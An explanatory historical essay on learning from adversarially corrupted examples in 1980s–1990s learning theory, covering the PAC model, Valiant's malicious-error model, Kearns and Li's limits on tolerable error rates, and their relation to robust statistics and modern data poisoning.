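# Learning from adversarial data in the 1980s and 1990s, and its bearing on data poisoning

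## Learning from examples, and how bad data was treated before 1985

Learning from adversarial data is a topic in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that uses proofs to settle what a program can and cannot learn from examples. In 1985, Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard University, asked whether a program can still find a rule when an adversary has written some of the examples. Over the next fifteen years, he and others worked out how much corruption a learner can tolerate and which algorithms come close to that limit. Security researchers now study a similar problem called data poisoning, in which an attacker changes or adds training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

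Valiant could ask about learning from bad examples because he had defined learning from good ones a year earlier. Others had worked on bad data for longer, including statisticians and mathematicians who studied guessing games in which some answers could be lies.

### The PAC model

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, counted a program as learned when a machine acquires it by any means other than explicit programming. He wanted to know which kinds of rule a machine can acquire that way in a feasible number of steps. His definition is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, restates it in what is now standard vocabulary.

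An *instance* is a description of one object, usually a string of n bits that record which of n attributes the object has. A *concept* is a rule that gives every instance a *label*, 1 for positive or 0 for negative. An *example* is an instance together with its label, and the *target* is the concept that labels the examples. The learner is given the *concept class*, the set of concepts from which the target comes, but not the target itself. From a supply of examples, it computes a *hypothesis*, its own rule for labelling instances.

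The instances come independently from a probability distribution D, which the learner does not know and which may be anything at all. The error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h and the target f disagree on a fresh instance from the same D. An algorithm PAC-learns a concept class if, for every target in the class, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis that satisfies

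Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

The accuracy parameter ε is the error that the hypothesis may have, and the confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the learner may fail altogether. An efficient learner must also run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. With n = 100, a procedure that takes n² steps finishes after 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. (Valiant's own definition differs in small ways. He used a single parameter h, with 1/h in place of both ε and δ, and his hypotheses could err only by rejecting instances that the target accepts.)

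Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, explain the need for two parameters with the example of a program that learns to tell lions from other animals. Midget lions may exist that are too rare to turn up in training. The program will misclassify them, but they will be just as rare later, so its error stays within ε. All the lions in the training sample might also, by bad luck, be able to walk on two legs. The program may then take this for a mark of lions and misclassify most of the lions it meets afterwards. δ limits the probability of such a sample.

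The midget lions do little harm only because training and test examples come from the same distribution. In his 1990 book, *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, Kearns compares the learner to a child in the jungle who has never seen an oncoming truck. The child's ignorance of trucks will probably never be exposed as long as he stays in the jungle. An adversary who writes some of the training examples removes this protection, because the sample no longer represents the distribution on which the hypothesis will be tested.

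How many examples does a PAC learner need? Suppose that it chooses from a finite set of |H| hypotheses and always outputs one that fits its whole sample. A hypothesis with error above ε fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits the sample is below |H|·e^(−εm). That quantity falls to δ once the sample reaches

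m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Servedio credits this bound to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. It depends on the assumptions that the examples are independent and that their labels are correct, and an adversary can violate both.

For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension takes the place of ln |H|. It is the size of the largest set of instances that concepts in the class can label in every possible way. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, because they can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any four points in the plane in all sixteen.

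### One false example against Valiant's procedure

Valiant's simplest learnable class is the class of conjunctions. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a conjunction is a list of literals that must all be true, such as "x1 and x2" or, for lions, "is a mammal and is large and has claws and has four legs". Valiant stated his procedure for a larger family of formulas that contains the conjunctions as its simplest case. For conjunctions it works as follows:

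1. Start with the hypothesis that contains all 2n literals, each variable together with its negation.
2. Draw a positive example.
3. Delete from the hypothesis every literal that is false in that example.
4. Repeat for the whole sample and output what is left.

Suppose there are four variables and the target is "x1 and x2". Three true positive examples are enough to find it. The last row adds a false one.

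| Positive example (x1 x2 x3 x4) | Literals deleted | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | all eight literals |
| 1100 | not-x1, not-x2, x3, x4 | x1, x2, not-x3, not-x4 |
| 1110 | not-x3 | x1, x2, not-x4 |
| 1101 | not-x4 | x1, x2 |
| 0011 (false) | x1, x2 | empty |

When the examples are correct, the deletions never remove a literal of the target, because each one is true in every positive example. The hypothesis therefore contains the whole target plus perhaps some superfluous literals, so it errs only by rejecting instances it should accept. Kearns bounds this error one literal at a time. A superfluous literal that is false in fewer than a fraction ε/2n of positive examples adds at most ε/2n to the error, and 2n such literals together add at most ε. A literal that is false more often than that should be deleted within about 2n/ε positive examples. With a sample of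 (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln(1/δ)) positive examples, the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

The false example gives 0011 the label 1, although the target rejects it. Both x1 and x2 are 0 in this example, so the procedure deletes them. The three true examples remove every other literal, which leaves an empty conjunction that accepts everything. If all sixteen instances are equally likely, the error rises from 0 to 3/4. The damage is the same whether the false example comes first or last, and no number of later true examples can repair it, because the procedure never puts a literal back. In the lion version, a single parrot labelled "lion" makes the procedure delete "mammal", "large" and "four legs", and the program may then take any animal with claws for a lion.

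More data makes this worse. There are 3ⁿ conjunctions over n variables, so for 20 variables, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the counting bound gives a sample of 532 examples. If each example has a 1 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, a sample of that size contains at least one false example with probability above 99 per cent, and one is enough for an adversary who can choose its content.

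A learner that also looked at negative examples would detect the problem, since the empty conjunction accepts them all, but it still could not identify which example to discard. Valiant returned to this fragility in 1985 with a model of malicious errors, and most of the later work addresses it.

### Robust statistics

Statisticians had already met the same problem in a simpler task, estimating a single number. For example, the measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean and a median of 10. If someone miscopies the 12 as 1,000, the mean rises to 207.6 but the median stays at 10. Replacing the 8 and the 9 in the original list with 1,000 does move the median, but only to 12. As long as the bad values are a minority, the median stays within the range of the original measurements. If three of the five values are bad, it can be any number.

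In 1960 John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, studied how little contamination is enough to change the usual ranking of estimators. He mixed two normal distributions with the same centre, one three times as wide as the other. On purely normal data the mean is the better estimator of the centre, and the median needs about 57 per cent more observations to match it. When one observation in ten comes from the wider distribution, the mean and the median have practically equal large-sample variances.

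Tukey's contamination had a known shape. Peter Huber dropped that assumption in 1964. In his contamination model each observation comes from the distribution

(1 − η)F + ηG,

where F is the distribution that the statistician believes in, η is the fraction of contamination, and G is unknown. Huber looked for the estimator with the smallest variance under the worst G, which he required to be symmetric about the same centre. For normal F he found a compromise between mean and median: observations near the centre count in full, and those beyond a certain distance have only a capped influence on the result.

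Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis added a cruder measure, the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of bad observations that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median, but for the mean it approaches zero as the sample grows, because one bad observation is always enough. One well-chosen example can likewise ruin Valiant's deletion procedure at any sample size.

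In Huber's 1964 model, the contamination G is fixed before anyone draws the sample, so the bad observations cannot be chosen in response to the good ones, as an adversary's could be. The breakdown point comes closer to modelling an adversary. David Donoho and Huber restated it in 1983 for a given finite sample, in which the bad values may be anything, including values chosen with the good ones in view. But statisticians had no ready-made method for learning rules. The median relies on numbers having an order and a middle, which conjunctions lack. Computation was a further obstacle, since robust estimators that are both accurate and fast in many dimensions date only from 2016.

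### Search with a limited number of lies

The other older treatment comes from a parlour game. A Responder thinks of an object, and a Questioner has to find it by asking questions, some of which the Responder answers falsely. The game is usually named after the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam. In his 1976 memoirs, Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number up to one million if the person answering may lie once or twice. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys fifty years of work on the game.

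Without lies, twenty questions are enough, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. With one lie, the obvious remedy is to ask every question twice, and a third time when the answers differ. This takes up to 41 questions. In *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, Rivest, Meyer and colleagues showed how to succeed with far fewer. They issued a preliminary report in 1978 and the journal version in 1980. They credit Ulam's memoirs with starting their interest in the problem.

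A counting argument gives the lower limit. Suppose that the Questioner has Q questions. For each number there are Q + 1 possible records of answers, one without a lie and Q with a single lie in some position. The Questioner must be able to tell the records of different numbers apart, and Q yes-or-no answers make only 2^Q records, so 2^Q must be at least n(Q + 1). For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few and 25 pass the test. The theorem of Rivest and colleagues puts the true figure at 25 or 26. In general they found that about

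log₂ n + E·log₂ log₂ n + O(E·log E)

comparisons of the form "is x at most c?" are enough to find one of n numbers when up to E answers are false. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, later proved that the same algorithm needs only O(log n + E) comparisons, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Valiant's deletion procedure fails because it deletes at the first contradiction, whereas this method drops a candidate number only when E + 1 answers have contradicted it. Until then, the candidate's weight is the number of ways the remaining lies could fall if it were the right number. With one lie allowed and q questions left, a candidate with no contradictions has weight q + 1, and a candidate with one contradiction has weight 1. The Questioner picks the question that comes nearest to splitting the total weight in half. To prove that nobody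 can do better, Rivest and colleagues imagine an opponent who always gives the answer that leaves the greater weight, a rule they call an "adversary answering strategy". The weights after "yes" and after "no" add up to the weight before the question, so no question can remove more than half of the weight against this opponent.

By 1980, then, computer scientists had a model of a worst-case opponent and a procedure that tolerates his lies. Valiant's setting is still very different. The Questioner chooses the questions, whereas a PAC learner takes whatever examples come. More importantly, Rivest and colleagues fix the maximum number of lies, E, in advance. They expressly set aside the case in which E grows with the number of questions, which earlier authors had shown to be equivalent to a problem about sending messages over a noisy channel. With a fixed limit, the Questioner can outlast the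 liar by asking more questions. A learner whose examples are bad at a constant *rate* cannot do the same, because every further batch of data brings new false examples.

### What Kearns and Li cited

Michael Kearns and Ming Li wrote the most thorough early study of hostile examples, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Their journal manuscript of about 1990 lists 26 references, though the published list may differ slightly. None of them is on robust statistics (Tukey, Huber and Hampel are all absent) or on search with lies. Ronald Rivest is cited, but for a paper on decision lists. Four references concern set cover, a problem in combinatorial optimisation. The longer bibliography in Kearns's book has 102 entries and also omits robust statistics and search with lies, although it includes textbooks on statistical pattern recognition.

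This is decent evidence that Kearns and Li took no theorem from either field, since they carefully credit the results they use, but they may still have known about both fields. Kearns revised his book at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, and thanks him in the preface, so the lack of a citation to the search paper is little reason to think the two men didn't know each other's interests. The list also doesn't establish what Valiant had read when he first proposed the model.

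Huber's model and Kearns and Li's both allow a fixed fraction of the data to be arbitrary, but that similarity does not prove that Kearns and Li borrowed from him either. The reason they give for their choice does not come from statistics. Valiant's definition already covers every possible distribution of examples, and they thought it would be odd to require that much generality and then assume that the errors take some convenient form.

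## The malicious-error model: what the adversary may do

Valiant (1985) introduced malicious errors in the "Robustness" section of *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, a paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He mainly wanted to know whether a program can learn rules of the form "A and B, or C and D" in polynomial time. He thought such rules important partly because people seem to like expressing knowledge that way. He gave algorithms for learning several kinds of them, then extended the algorithms to cope with some errors in the examples.

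The extension changes only the source of the examples. Computer scientists call this source an *oracle*, because the learner can ask it for an example but cannot see how it works. An oracle with error rate η gives a correct example with probability 1 − η. With probability η, it gives an example that the learner can assume nothing about. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe this as flipping a biased coin before each example. On heads, the learner gets an instance from the usual distribution with its correct label. On tails, an adversary picks both the instance and the label, and the algorithm has to succeed whatever the adversary chooses.

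### Counting contradictions before deleting a term

Valiant's rules are formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are conjunctions, called *terms*, joined by "or". In a k-DNF formula, each term has at most k literals. Suppose the target for "dangerous animal" is the 2-DNF formula "is venomous, or is large and has claws". An animal that satisfies either term is dangerous, so a harmless animal satisfies neither.

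With perfect data, a program can learn such a formula from negative examples alone, here the harmless animals, by the mirror image of the deletion procedure for conjunctions. It starts with every possible term of at most k literals and deletes each term that is true in a negative example, so a single viper with the label "harmless" deletes "is venomous" for good. Valiant's modified procedure counts before it deletes:

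1. List all N candidate terms and set a counter for each to zero.
2. Draw a sample of m supposedly negative examples.
3. For each example, add one to the counter of every term that is true in it.
4. At the end, drop the terms whose counters have reached a threshold, and output the rest with "or" between them.

The viper now adds one to the counter of "is venomous", but the term stays. Genuine negative examples never raise the counter of a target term, so only the adversary can, and he gets only about ηm turns. Every genuine rabbit and sheep contradicts a wrong term such as "has fur", and the adversary cannot undo these contradictions.

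Valiant's threshold is a fraction of the sample, so it rises with the number of false examples, whereas the limit in the search procedure of Rivest and colleagues is fixed.

Kearns and Li give explicit constants for a similar procedure, which learns rules that depend only on how many attributes an instance has. With their constants, and N terms in place of their n attributes, the threshold for a sample of m negative examples is εm/4N, and the procedure tolerates an error rate of up to ε/8N. With 50 attributes and k = 2, there are 5,000 candidate terms (100 single literals and 4,900 pairs). For ε = 0.1, the procedure tolerates an error rate of up to 1 in 400,000. At that rate, in a sample of 20 million negative examples, the adversary gets about 50 turns, and the threshold is 100.

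| Candidate term | Expected counter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target term, if every false example is aimed at it | 50 | kept |
| Wrong term, true in 1 of 10,000 genuine negative examples | about 2,000 | dropped |
| Wrong term, true in 1 of 1,000,000 genuine negative examples | about 20 | kept |

The adversary might be lucky with the coin, but by a standard tail bound, the chance that he gets 100 turns is less than one in ten million. Rare wrong terms do survive, and they make the hypothesis accept some instances it should reject. But each surviving wrong term is almost certainly true in fewer than 1 in 100,000 genuine negative examples, so even 5,000 of them would add at most 5 per cent to the error, which is within ε.

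If the threshold were only 40, the adversary could return the same instance satisfying a target term on every turn until the procedure dropped the term. One instance can satisfy several target terms, so he might make the procedure drop them all at once.

A threshold that is too high can instead make the procedure accept negative examples. Suppose the target is the single literal x50, and every negative example has exactly two of the other 49 attributes, with all 1,176 pairs equally common. Each term "xi and xj" is then true in 1 of 1,176 negative examples. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the procedure keeps all these terms, which together accept every negative example. Yet the procedure would need that threshold, with the same safety margin, to withstand an error rate of just 1 in 2,000.

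The tolerable rate therefore shrinks as the number of candidate terms grows. Kearns and Li state Valiant's result as a rate of order ε/nᵏ. With 50 attributes and terms of up to three literals, there are 161,800 candidates, and with the constants above, the tolerable rate is one false example in about 13 million.

These figures help explain why Valiant suggested that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", as quoted by Kearns and Li. In 1985 this was a conjecture, because the weakness of his own algorithms did not rule out better ones. Kearns and Li later partly confirmed it by proving that no learner can tolerate a malicious error rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. For ε = 0.1, however, that limit is about 9 per cent, far above 1 in 400,000.

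The adversary seems to have attracted little notice at first. In *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins reviewed all 31 learning papers at the conference and mentioned Valiant's error tolerance only briefly. They reported that his algorithms could handle "modest amounts of noise", though not in combination with another of his extensions, and they did not mention an adversary.

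### Kearns and Li's definition

Kearns and Li set out the adversary's powers in full. Both were at Harvard at the time, and Valiant was Kearns's doctoral supervisor. They issued a technical report in 1987 and presented the results at the Symposium on the Theory of Computing in Chicago in 1988. The work also became a chapter of Kearns's dissertation, which he completed in May 1989 and then revised as a book. Recent papers often cite the journal version, which came out only in 1993, and this makes the work look newer than it is. Angluin and Laird were already reporting the main limit on error rates from Kearns and Li's work in a manuscript they revised in November 1987.

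In Kearns and Li's version, the learner has two oracles, one for positive and one for negative examples, and chooses which to call. Each call independently goes to the adversary with probability η. The adversary may then return any instance, and the learner receives it as an example of the kind it requested. If the learner requests a lion, the adversary can return a parrot, or even a winged lion, which has probability zero under the true distribution.

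When he makes his choice, the adversary knows:

- the target concept;
- the distributions of genuine positive and negative examples;
- the error rate η;
- the learner's computation so far, including its current internal state.

The adversary could, for instance, see that the counter for "is venomous" in Valiant's procedure stands at 99 and use his next turn to push it to 100. He also has unlimited computing power, so a learner in this model cannot rely, as a cryptographer can, on a problem that would take an opponent centuries to solve.

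The adversary's powers have limits. He cannot foresee any random choices the learner will make, such as which examples to set aside for testing, or which genuine examples the oracles will return later. He also cannot choose when he gets a turn, because a coin flip decides that. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) contrast him on this point with the adversary of the later "nasty noise" model, who sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to corrupt.

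On his turns, the adversary may return a genuine example instead of a false one, so the actual rate of false examples can be anything up to η. Kearns and Li therefore gave the learner only an upper bound on the error rate. They did not expect anyone to know the exact rate in practice, and thought it might well vary over time.

Kearns and Li separated the two oracles to study learners that use only one kind of example, as Valiant's counting procedure does. They cite a proof by Haussler and colleagues that, without errors, the separation does not change what is learnable in polynomial time. It does change what counts as a good hypothesis for a given ε, because the hypothesis must have error below ε on the positive examples and, separately, on the negative ones. If one animal in a hundred is dangerous, a program that calls every animal harmless is wrong only 1 per cent of the time overall, but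 it fails under Kearns and Li's definition because it is wrong about every dangerous animal.

Using separate oracles for positive and negative examples also restricts the adversary. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent and one animal in a hundred is dangerous. With a single stream of examples, the adversary could make false "dangerous" examples outnumber genuine ones by about five to one. With a separate positive oracle, about 95 per cent of the "dangerous" examples the learner receives are genuine.

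Kearns and Li measure success on clean data. The hypothesis has to predict well on the true distributions, and they explicitly do not ask the learner to "fit the noise". A program that learns about lions from a bad textbook will still be used to recognize real lions. Angluin and Laird make a related point about examples sent over a noisy line, where errors may turn one instance into another. Accuracy on the instances that arrive is then "not necessarily what is wanted", because they may follow a different distribution from the originals. Measuring success on clean data also means that the adversary can corrupt the training examples but not the instances on which the hypothesis is later used.

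### Faulty teachers and broken equipment

Kearns and Li describe an adversary "whose goal is to foil the learning algorithm", but nobody in their practical examples has such a goal. They mention an expert system whose human teacher is occasionally wrong, training examples that arrive over unreliable communication equipment, and hardware errors, which may be rare but can mangle data in highly unpredictable ways. The adversary stood for ignorance about the errors. The survey by Kearns and colleagues defines a malicious error as one "about which we can make no assumptions" and offers an adversary's choice as an example.

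*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) lists Valiant's paper and Kearns and Li's among "classic work on data poisoning attacks", in which the attacker wants only to raise the overall error rate. This description is fair to the mathematics, since a proof that holds for every possible error also holds for errors that someone plants on purpose. But it is misleading as history, because the teacher and the hardware that introduce the errors are not attackers.

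The model assumes worst-case errors even though the real worry was faulty equipment. This assumption matches the generality of a theory that allows any distribution of examples, and it also has a practical advantage. With a guarantee that held only for errors of a particular form, users would have to study how their teacher makes mistakes or how their line fails, which they may have no means of doing. A guarantee against the adversary covers the teacher, the line and any mixture of the two, as long as the total error rate is low enough.

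The disadvantage of this model is that it is pessimistic. Kearns and Li prove limits by constructing a clever adversary, and those limits may have little relevance when the teacher is merely careless. Angluin and Laird showed that some classes remain learnable in polynomial time at any error rate below one half if the errors are independent random flips of the labels.

The model still makes one strong assumption, that errors arrive independently and at a limited rate. Some limit is necessary. If the error rate η were one half, the adversary could use every turn on the positive oracle to return a genuine negative example, and every turn on the negative oracle to return a genuine positive one. Both oracles would then return the same even mixture, and the learner could not tell them apart.

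Independence between errors is harder to defend, because when equipment malfunctions, it often does so repeatedly for a short time. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold in a stronger model, where the adversary may alter a fixed fraction η of the sample in any way he likes, and that this model realistically captures such "error bursts". It is close to what later authors call nasty noise.

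Valiant's counting procedure can tolerate the change. It uses only totals, so 50 false examples do the same damage in one burst as when scattered through the sample. An adversary who chooses which examples to replace can also remove genuine contradictions, but 50 replacements lower a wrong term's counter by at most 50. A wrong term that is true in 1 of 100,000 negative examples starts with about 200 contradictions in the sample of 20 million, so at least about 150 would remain, which is still above the threshold of 100.

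## How much corruption any learner can survive

At an error rate of one half, an adversary can make the positive and negative oracles return the same mixture of examples. Kearns and Li noticed that he can defeat a learner with far less. He only has to make two possible *targets* produce the same examples, and for that an error rate slightly below ε is enough. Their Theorem 1 states that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches

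ε/(1 + ε).

The theorem holds regardless of the learner's running time, the number of examples it draws or the form of its hypothesis. It applies to any class with two concepts such that some instance satisfies both, some instance satisfies neither, and each concept accepts an instance that the other rejects. Every class that Kearns and Li studied meets this condition.

### Two rules and four animals

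Kearns and Li call their technique the *method of induced distributions*. The induced distribution is the distribution of the examples the learner receives, both genuine and false. To apply the method, they choose two targets such that any hypothesis accurate enough for one is too inaccurate for the other. They then give the adversary a strategy for each target so that both targets induce the same distribution.

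Suppose that the rule for "dangerous animal" is either "has claws" or "is venomous", and that only four kinds of animal exist. Bears have claws, vipers have venom, Komodo dragons have both and sheep have neither. With ε = 0.1, the genuine examples come from these distributions:

- If the target is "has claws", 10 per cent of dangerous animals are bears and 90 per cent are Komodo dragons. Of the harmless animals, 10 per cent are vipers and 90 per cent are sheep.
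- If the target is "is venomous", bears and vipers change places.

When the target is "has claws", the adversary answers every request for a dangerous animal with a viper and every request for a harmless one with a bear. When the target is "is venomous", he does the reverse. Suppose the error rate is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent, so that 10/11 of the examples are genuine.

| Learner requests | Learner receives | Probability if the target is "has claws" | Probability if the target is "is venomous" |
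|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous animal | bear | 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 (genuine) | 1/11 (false) |
| dangerous animal | Komodo dragon | 10/11 × 9/10 = 9/11 (genuine) | 10/11 × 9/10 = 9/11 (genuine) |
| dangerous animal | viper | 1/11 (false) | 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 (genuine) |
| harmless animal | bear | 1/11 (false) | 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 (genuine) |
| harmless animal | sheep | 10/11 × 9/10 = 9/11 (genuine) | 10/11 × 9/10 = 9/11 (genuine) |
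| harmless animal | viper | 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 (genuine) | 1/11 (false) |

The probabilities agree in every row, so the learner cannot tell from the examples which rule is the target. It must still classify bears and vipers. If the target is "has claws", a hypothesis that calls bears harmless misclassifies 10 per cent of dangerous animals, and one that calls vipers dangerous misclassifies 10 per cent of harmless animals. Neither error is below ε, so a good hypothesis must call bears dangerous and vipers harmless. If the target is "is venomous", it must do the opposite.

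The examples have the same distribution under both targets, so even if the learner chooses its hypothesis at random, its probability of choosing any given hypothesis is the same under both. The probability that it picks a hypothesis good for "has claws" and the probability that it picks one good for "is venomous" add up to at most 1. So the learner fails at least half the time on at least one of the targets. More examples would only improve its estimate of the shared distribution.

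In general, the learner receives the rare animal as a genuine example with probability (1 − η)ε, and its rival as a false one with probability η. These probabilities are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a higher error rate can give genuine examples on his extra turns. At a rate of 20 per cent, he would give a false example on 5 out of every 11 of his turns and a genuine one on the rest, which brings the rate of false examples back to 1/11.

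This adversary uses very few of his powers. He knows the target, but he never looks at the learner's internal state and computes nothing, so the limit would be the same for an adversary who could do neither. He does need the freedom to choose the instance. If errors in the positive examples were harmless animals drawn at random, only one in ten of them would be a viper when the target is "has claws", and the learner would see ten genuine bears for every false viper. This is why learners can withstand much higher rates of random label noise.

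*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof for a learner with a single stream of labelled examples. It uses only two instances. The common one has probability 1 − ε, and the two targets agree on it. The rare one has probability ε, and they disagree on it. The adversary always returns the rare instance with the wrong label. For ε = 0.1 and η = 1/11, out of every 11 examples the learner sees, on average 9 are the common instance and 2 are the rare one, once with each label. Here the distribution of genuine instances is the same under both targets, so even a learner that knew this distribution in advance would fail.

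### The limit as a floor on error

The theorem also sets a floor on the learner's error for a given error rate η in the data. The adversary does best when a rare instance has probability η/(1 − η), and no learner can guarantee an error below that figure. The floor is 1.01 per cent when η is 1 per cent, and 5.3 per cent when η is 5 per cent. It then rises faster, to 25 per cent when η is 20 per cent and 50 per cent when η is one third, at which point no learner can guarantee a lower error than a coin toss.

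For small η, the learner loses roughly one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point of corruption. Kearns and Li say informally that 90 per cent accuracy requires less than about 10 per cent error in the data. Unlike the error rates that Valiant's procedures could tolerate, this limit does not fall as the number of attributes grows.

With enough data, a learner can get as close to the floor as it likes by minimising disagreements, which means choosing the hypothesis that contradicts the fewest training examples. The target contradicts only false examples, which make up at most a fraction η of a large sample. A hypothesis with error ε contradicts at least a fraction (1 − η)ε, because it is wrong on that many genuine examples. If (1 − η)ε is greater than η, the target contradicts fewer examples, so the learner will not choose that hypothesis. But computing which hypothesis has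 the fewest disagreements may take far too long.

### Learners that see only one kind of example

Valiant's counting procedure is weak largely because it uses only negative examples. Theorem 2 of Kearns and Li sets a far lower limit on the corruption a learner can survive if it requests only positive or only negative examples.

Suppose a learner must identify lions using a conjunction of attributes drawn from a list of 100, and an animal is a lion exactly when it has attribute 37. The learner sees only positive examples. Of the genuine lions, 90 per cent have all 100 attributes, and the remaining 10 per cent each lack exactly one of the other 99 attributes, chosen uniformly at random. Every animal that is not a lion lacks only attribute 37.

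The adversary returns this last kind of animal on each of his turns. If his error rate is 1 in 991, the learner sees 100 kinds of incomplete lion, each in 1 of every 991 examples. Ninety-nine of the kinds are genuine and one is false, but all are equally common, so the learner would see the same mix of examples if attribute 62 were the essential one.

The learner cannot reject all 100 kinds, because it would then reject 10 per cent of genuine lions. It has to accept at least one, and if it accepts the kind without attribute 37, its hypothesis accepts every animal that is not a lion.

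For a class in which the same construction works with t concepts, the limit is ε/(t − 1 + ε), or approximately ε/(t − 1). With t = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for learners that see both kinds of example.

Theorem 2, however, proves this limit only for learners whose failure probability δ must be below 1/t, which for 100 attributes means succeeding more than 99 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a learner could accept one incomplete kind at random and reject the other 99. It would wrongly reject just under 10 per cent of the genuine lions and would go badly wrong only if it had picked the false kind, which happens 1 time in 100. Kearns and Li did not know whether a different proof could remove the requirement on δ.

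A handful of negative examples would show the learner which attribute mattered. With the same error rate on the negative oracle, 990 out of 991 of the animals it returned would lack attribute 37. To hide the target from a learner with both oracles, the adversary has to corrupt both streams so that they are consistent with the same wrong target. He does this in the bear and viper example, but he needs an error rate of 1/11.

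Kearns and Li also showed the advantage for symmetric functions, the rules that depend only on how many attributes an instance has. With only one kind of example, no learner can tolerate a rate of ε/(n − 1) or more, where n is the number of attributes. With both kinds, a simple procedure tolerates a rate of ε/8 for any n. For each possible number of attributes, it counts the positive and negative examples and chooses the majority label. The adversary must have supplied every example with a false label, so the sample contains at least one false example for each example the majority overrules.

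Valiant's procedure looks better when compared with the one-sided limit. For 2-DNF formulas over 50 attributes, the construction uses one concept for each of the 1,225 pairs of attributes. At ε = 0.1, no learner that uses only negative examples can tolerate more than about 1 false example in 12,000, again if it has to be very reliable. The explicit constants for the counting procedure gave a tolerance of 1 in 400,000, about 33 times lower. In general, Kearns and Li found that Valiant's procedures for conjunctions and k-DNF formulas come within a constant factor of the best possible rate for one-sided learners. Valiant's suspicion that learning is feasible only at very low error rates was correct for the kind of learner he had designed.

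This weakness has little to do with malice. In the lion example, all the animals that are not lions are of the same kind, so an adversary who picks one deliberately does no more harm than a teacher who mislabels one at random. The limit for one-sided learners therefore also holds for random label noise. For some of the same classes, a learner that sees both kinds of example can tolerate a rate of random label noise approaching one half, so the second kind helps even more against random noise than against an adversary.

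### The number of examples needed near the limit

Theorem 1 rules out learning at and above the limit but gives no indication of how hard it is just below. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues took up that question in a series of papers that culminated in a 1999 article in the *Journal of the ACM*. An earlier conference version, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, gives the main result on sample size. Let Δ be the distance between the actual error rate and the limit, Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η. For a class with VC dimension d, any learner needs on the order of

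ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples.

The term ε/Δ² is roughly the number of examples needed to tell two nearly equal frequencies apart. Just below the limit, the correct label of the rare instance appears more often than the false one by a margin of only about Δ, which a smaller sample can't reliably distinguish from chance variation. The term d/Δ has the same form as the number of examples a learner needs when the data contain no errors, but with Δ in place of the permitted error ε.

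For minimising disagreements, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that when Δ is small compared with ε, the strategy needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples. If d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore the constant factors that these formulas leave open, the difference is large:

| Error rate η | ε/Δ² + d/Δ | dε/Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10,000 | 84,000 |
| 9% | 231,000 | 12,100,000 |

A learner that only counts contradictions has no defence against the following attack, so the larger number is not simply the result of a loose analysis. Suppose that d rare instances have a combined probability of 2ε, and that the adversary wants the learner to misclassify half of them. On average he is short of false examples by about Δ times the sample size. But some of the rare instances will by chance appear less often than expected, and he needs fewer false examples to outvote the genuine ones there. A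 rough calculation shows that these reductions, added up over the d instances, cover his shortfall until the sample reaches about dε/Δ².

For the class of all subsets of d elements, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave a better algorithm, which needs only about ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Because there is such a class for every VC dimension d, nobody can raise the general lower bound by much. They also showed that for any class of large enough VC dimension, there are distributions on which this algorithm beats minimising disagreements. The advantage disappears when η is well below the limit. At η = ε/2, for example, Δ is close to ε/2, and both formulas grow in proportion to d/ε.

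### Hypotheses that toss a coin

In the bear and viper example, a hypothesis could also classify each bear or viper by coin toss. Whichever rule is the target, it would be wrong about half the bears and half the vipers, so its error would be 5 per cent on dangerous animals and 5 per cent on harmless ones. Theorem 1 seems to rule out errors below 10 per cent on both.

Kearns and Li remark in their definitions that all their results also hold for such randomised hypotheses. This is a slip for Theorem 1 as stated, because the proof relies on the hypothesis giving each animal one fixed label. The theorem does hold for randomised hypotheses with 2ε in place of ε, which raises the limit to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or one sixth for ε = 0.1.

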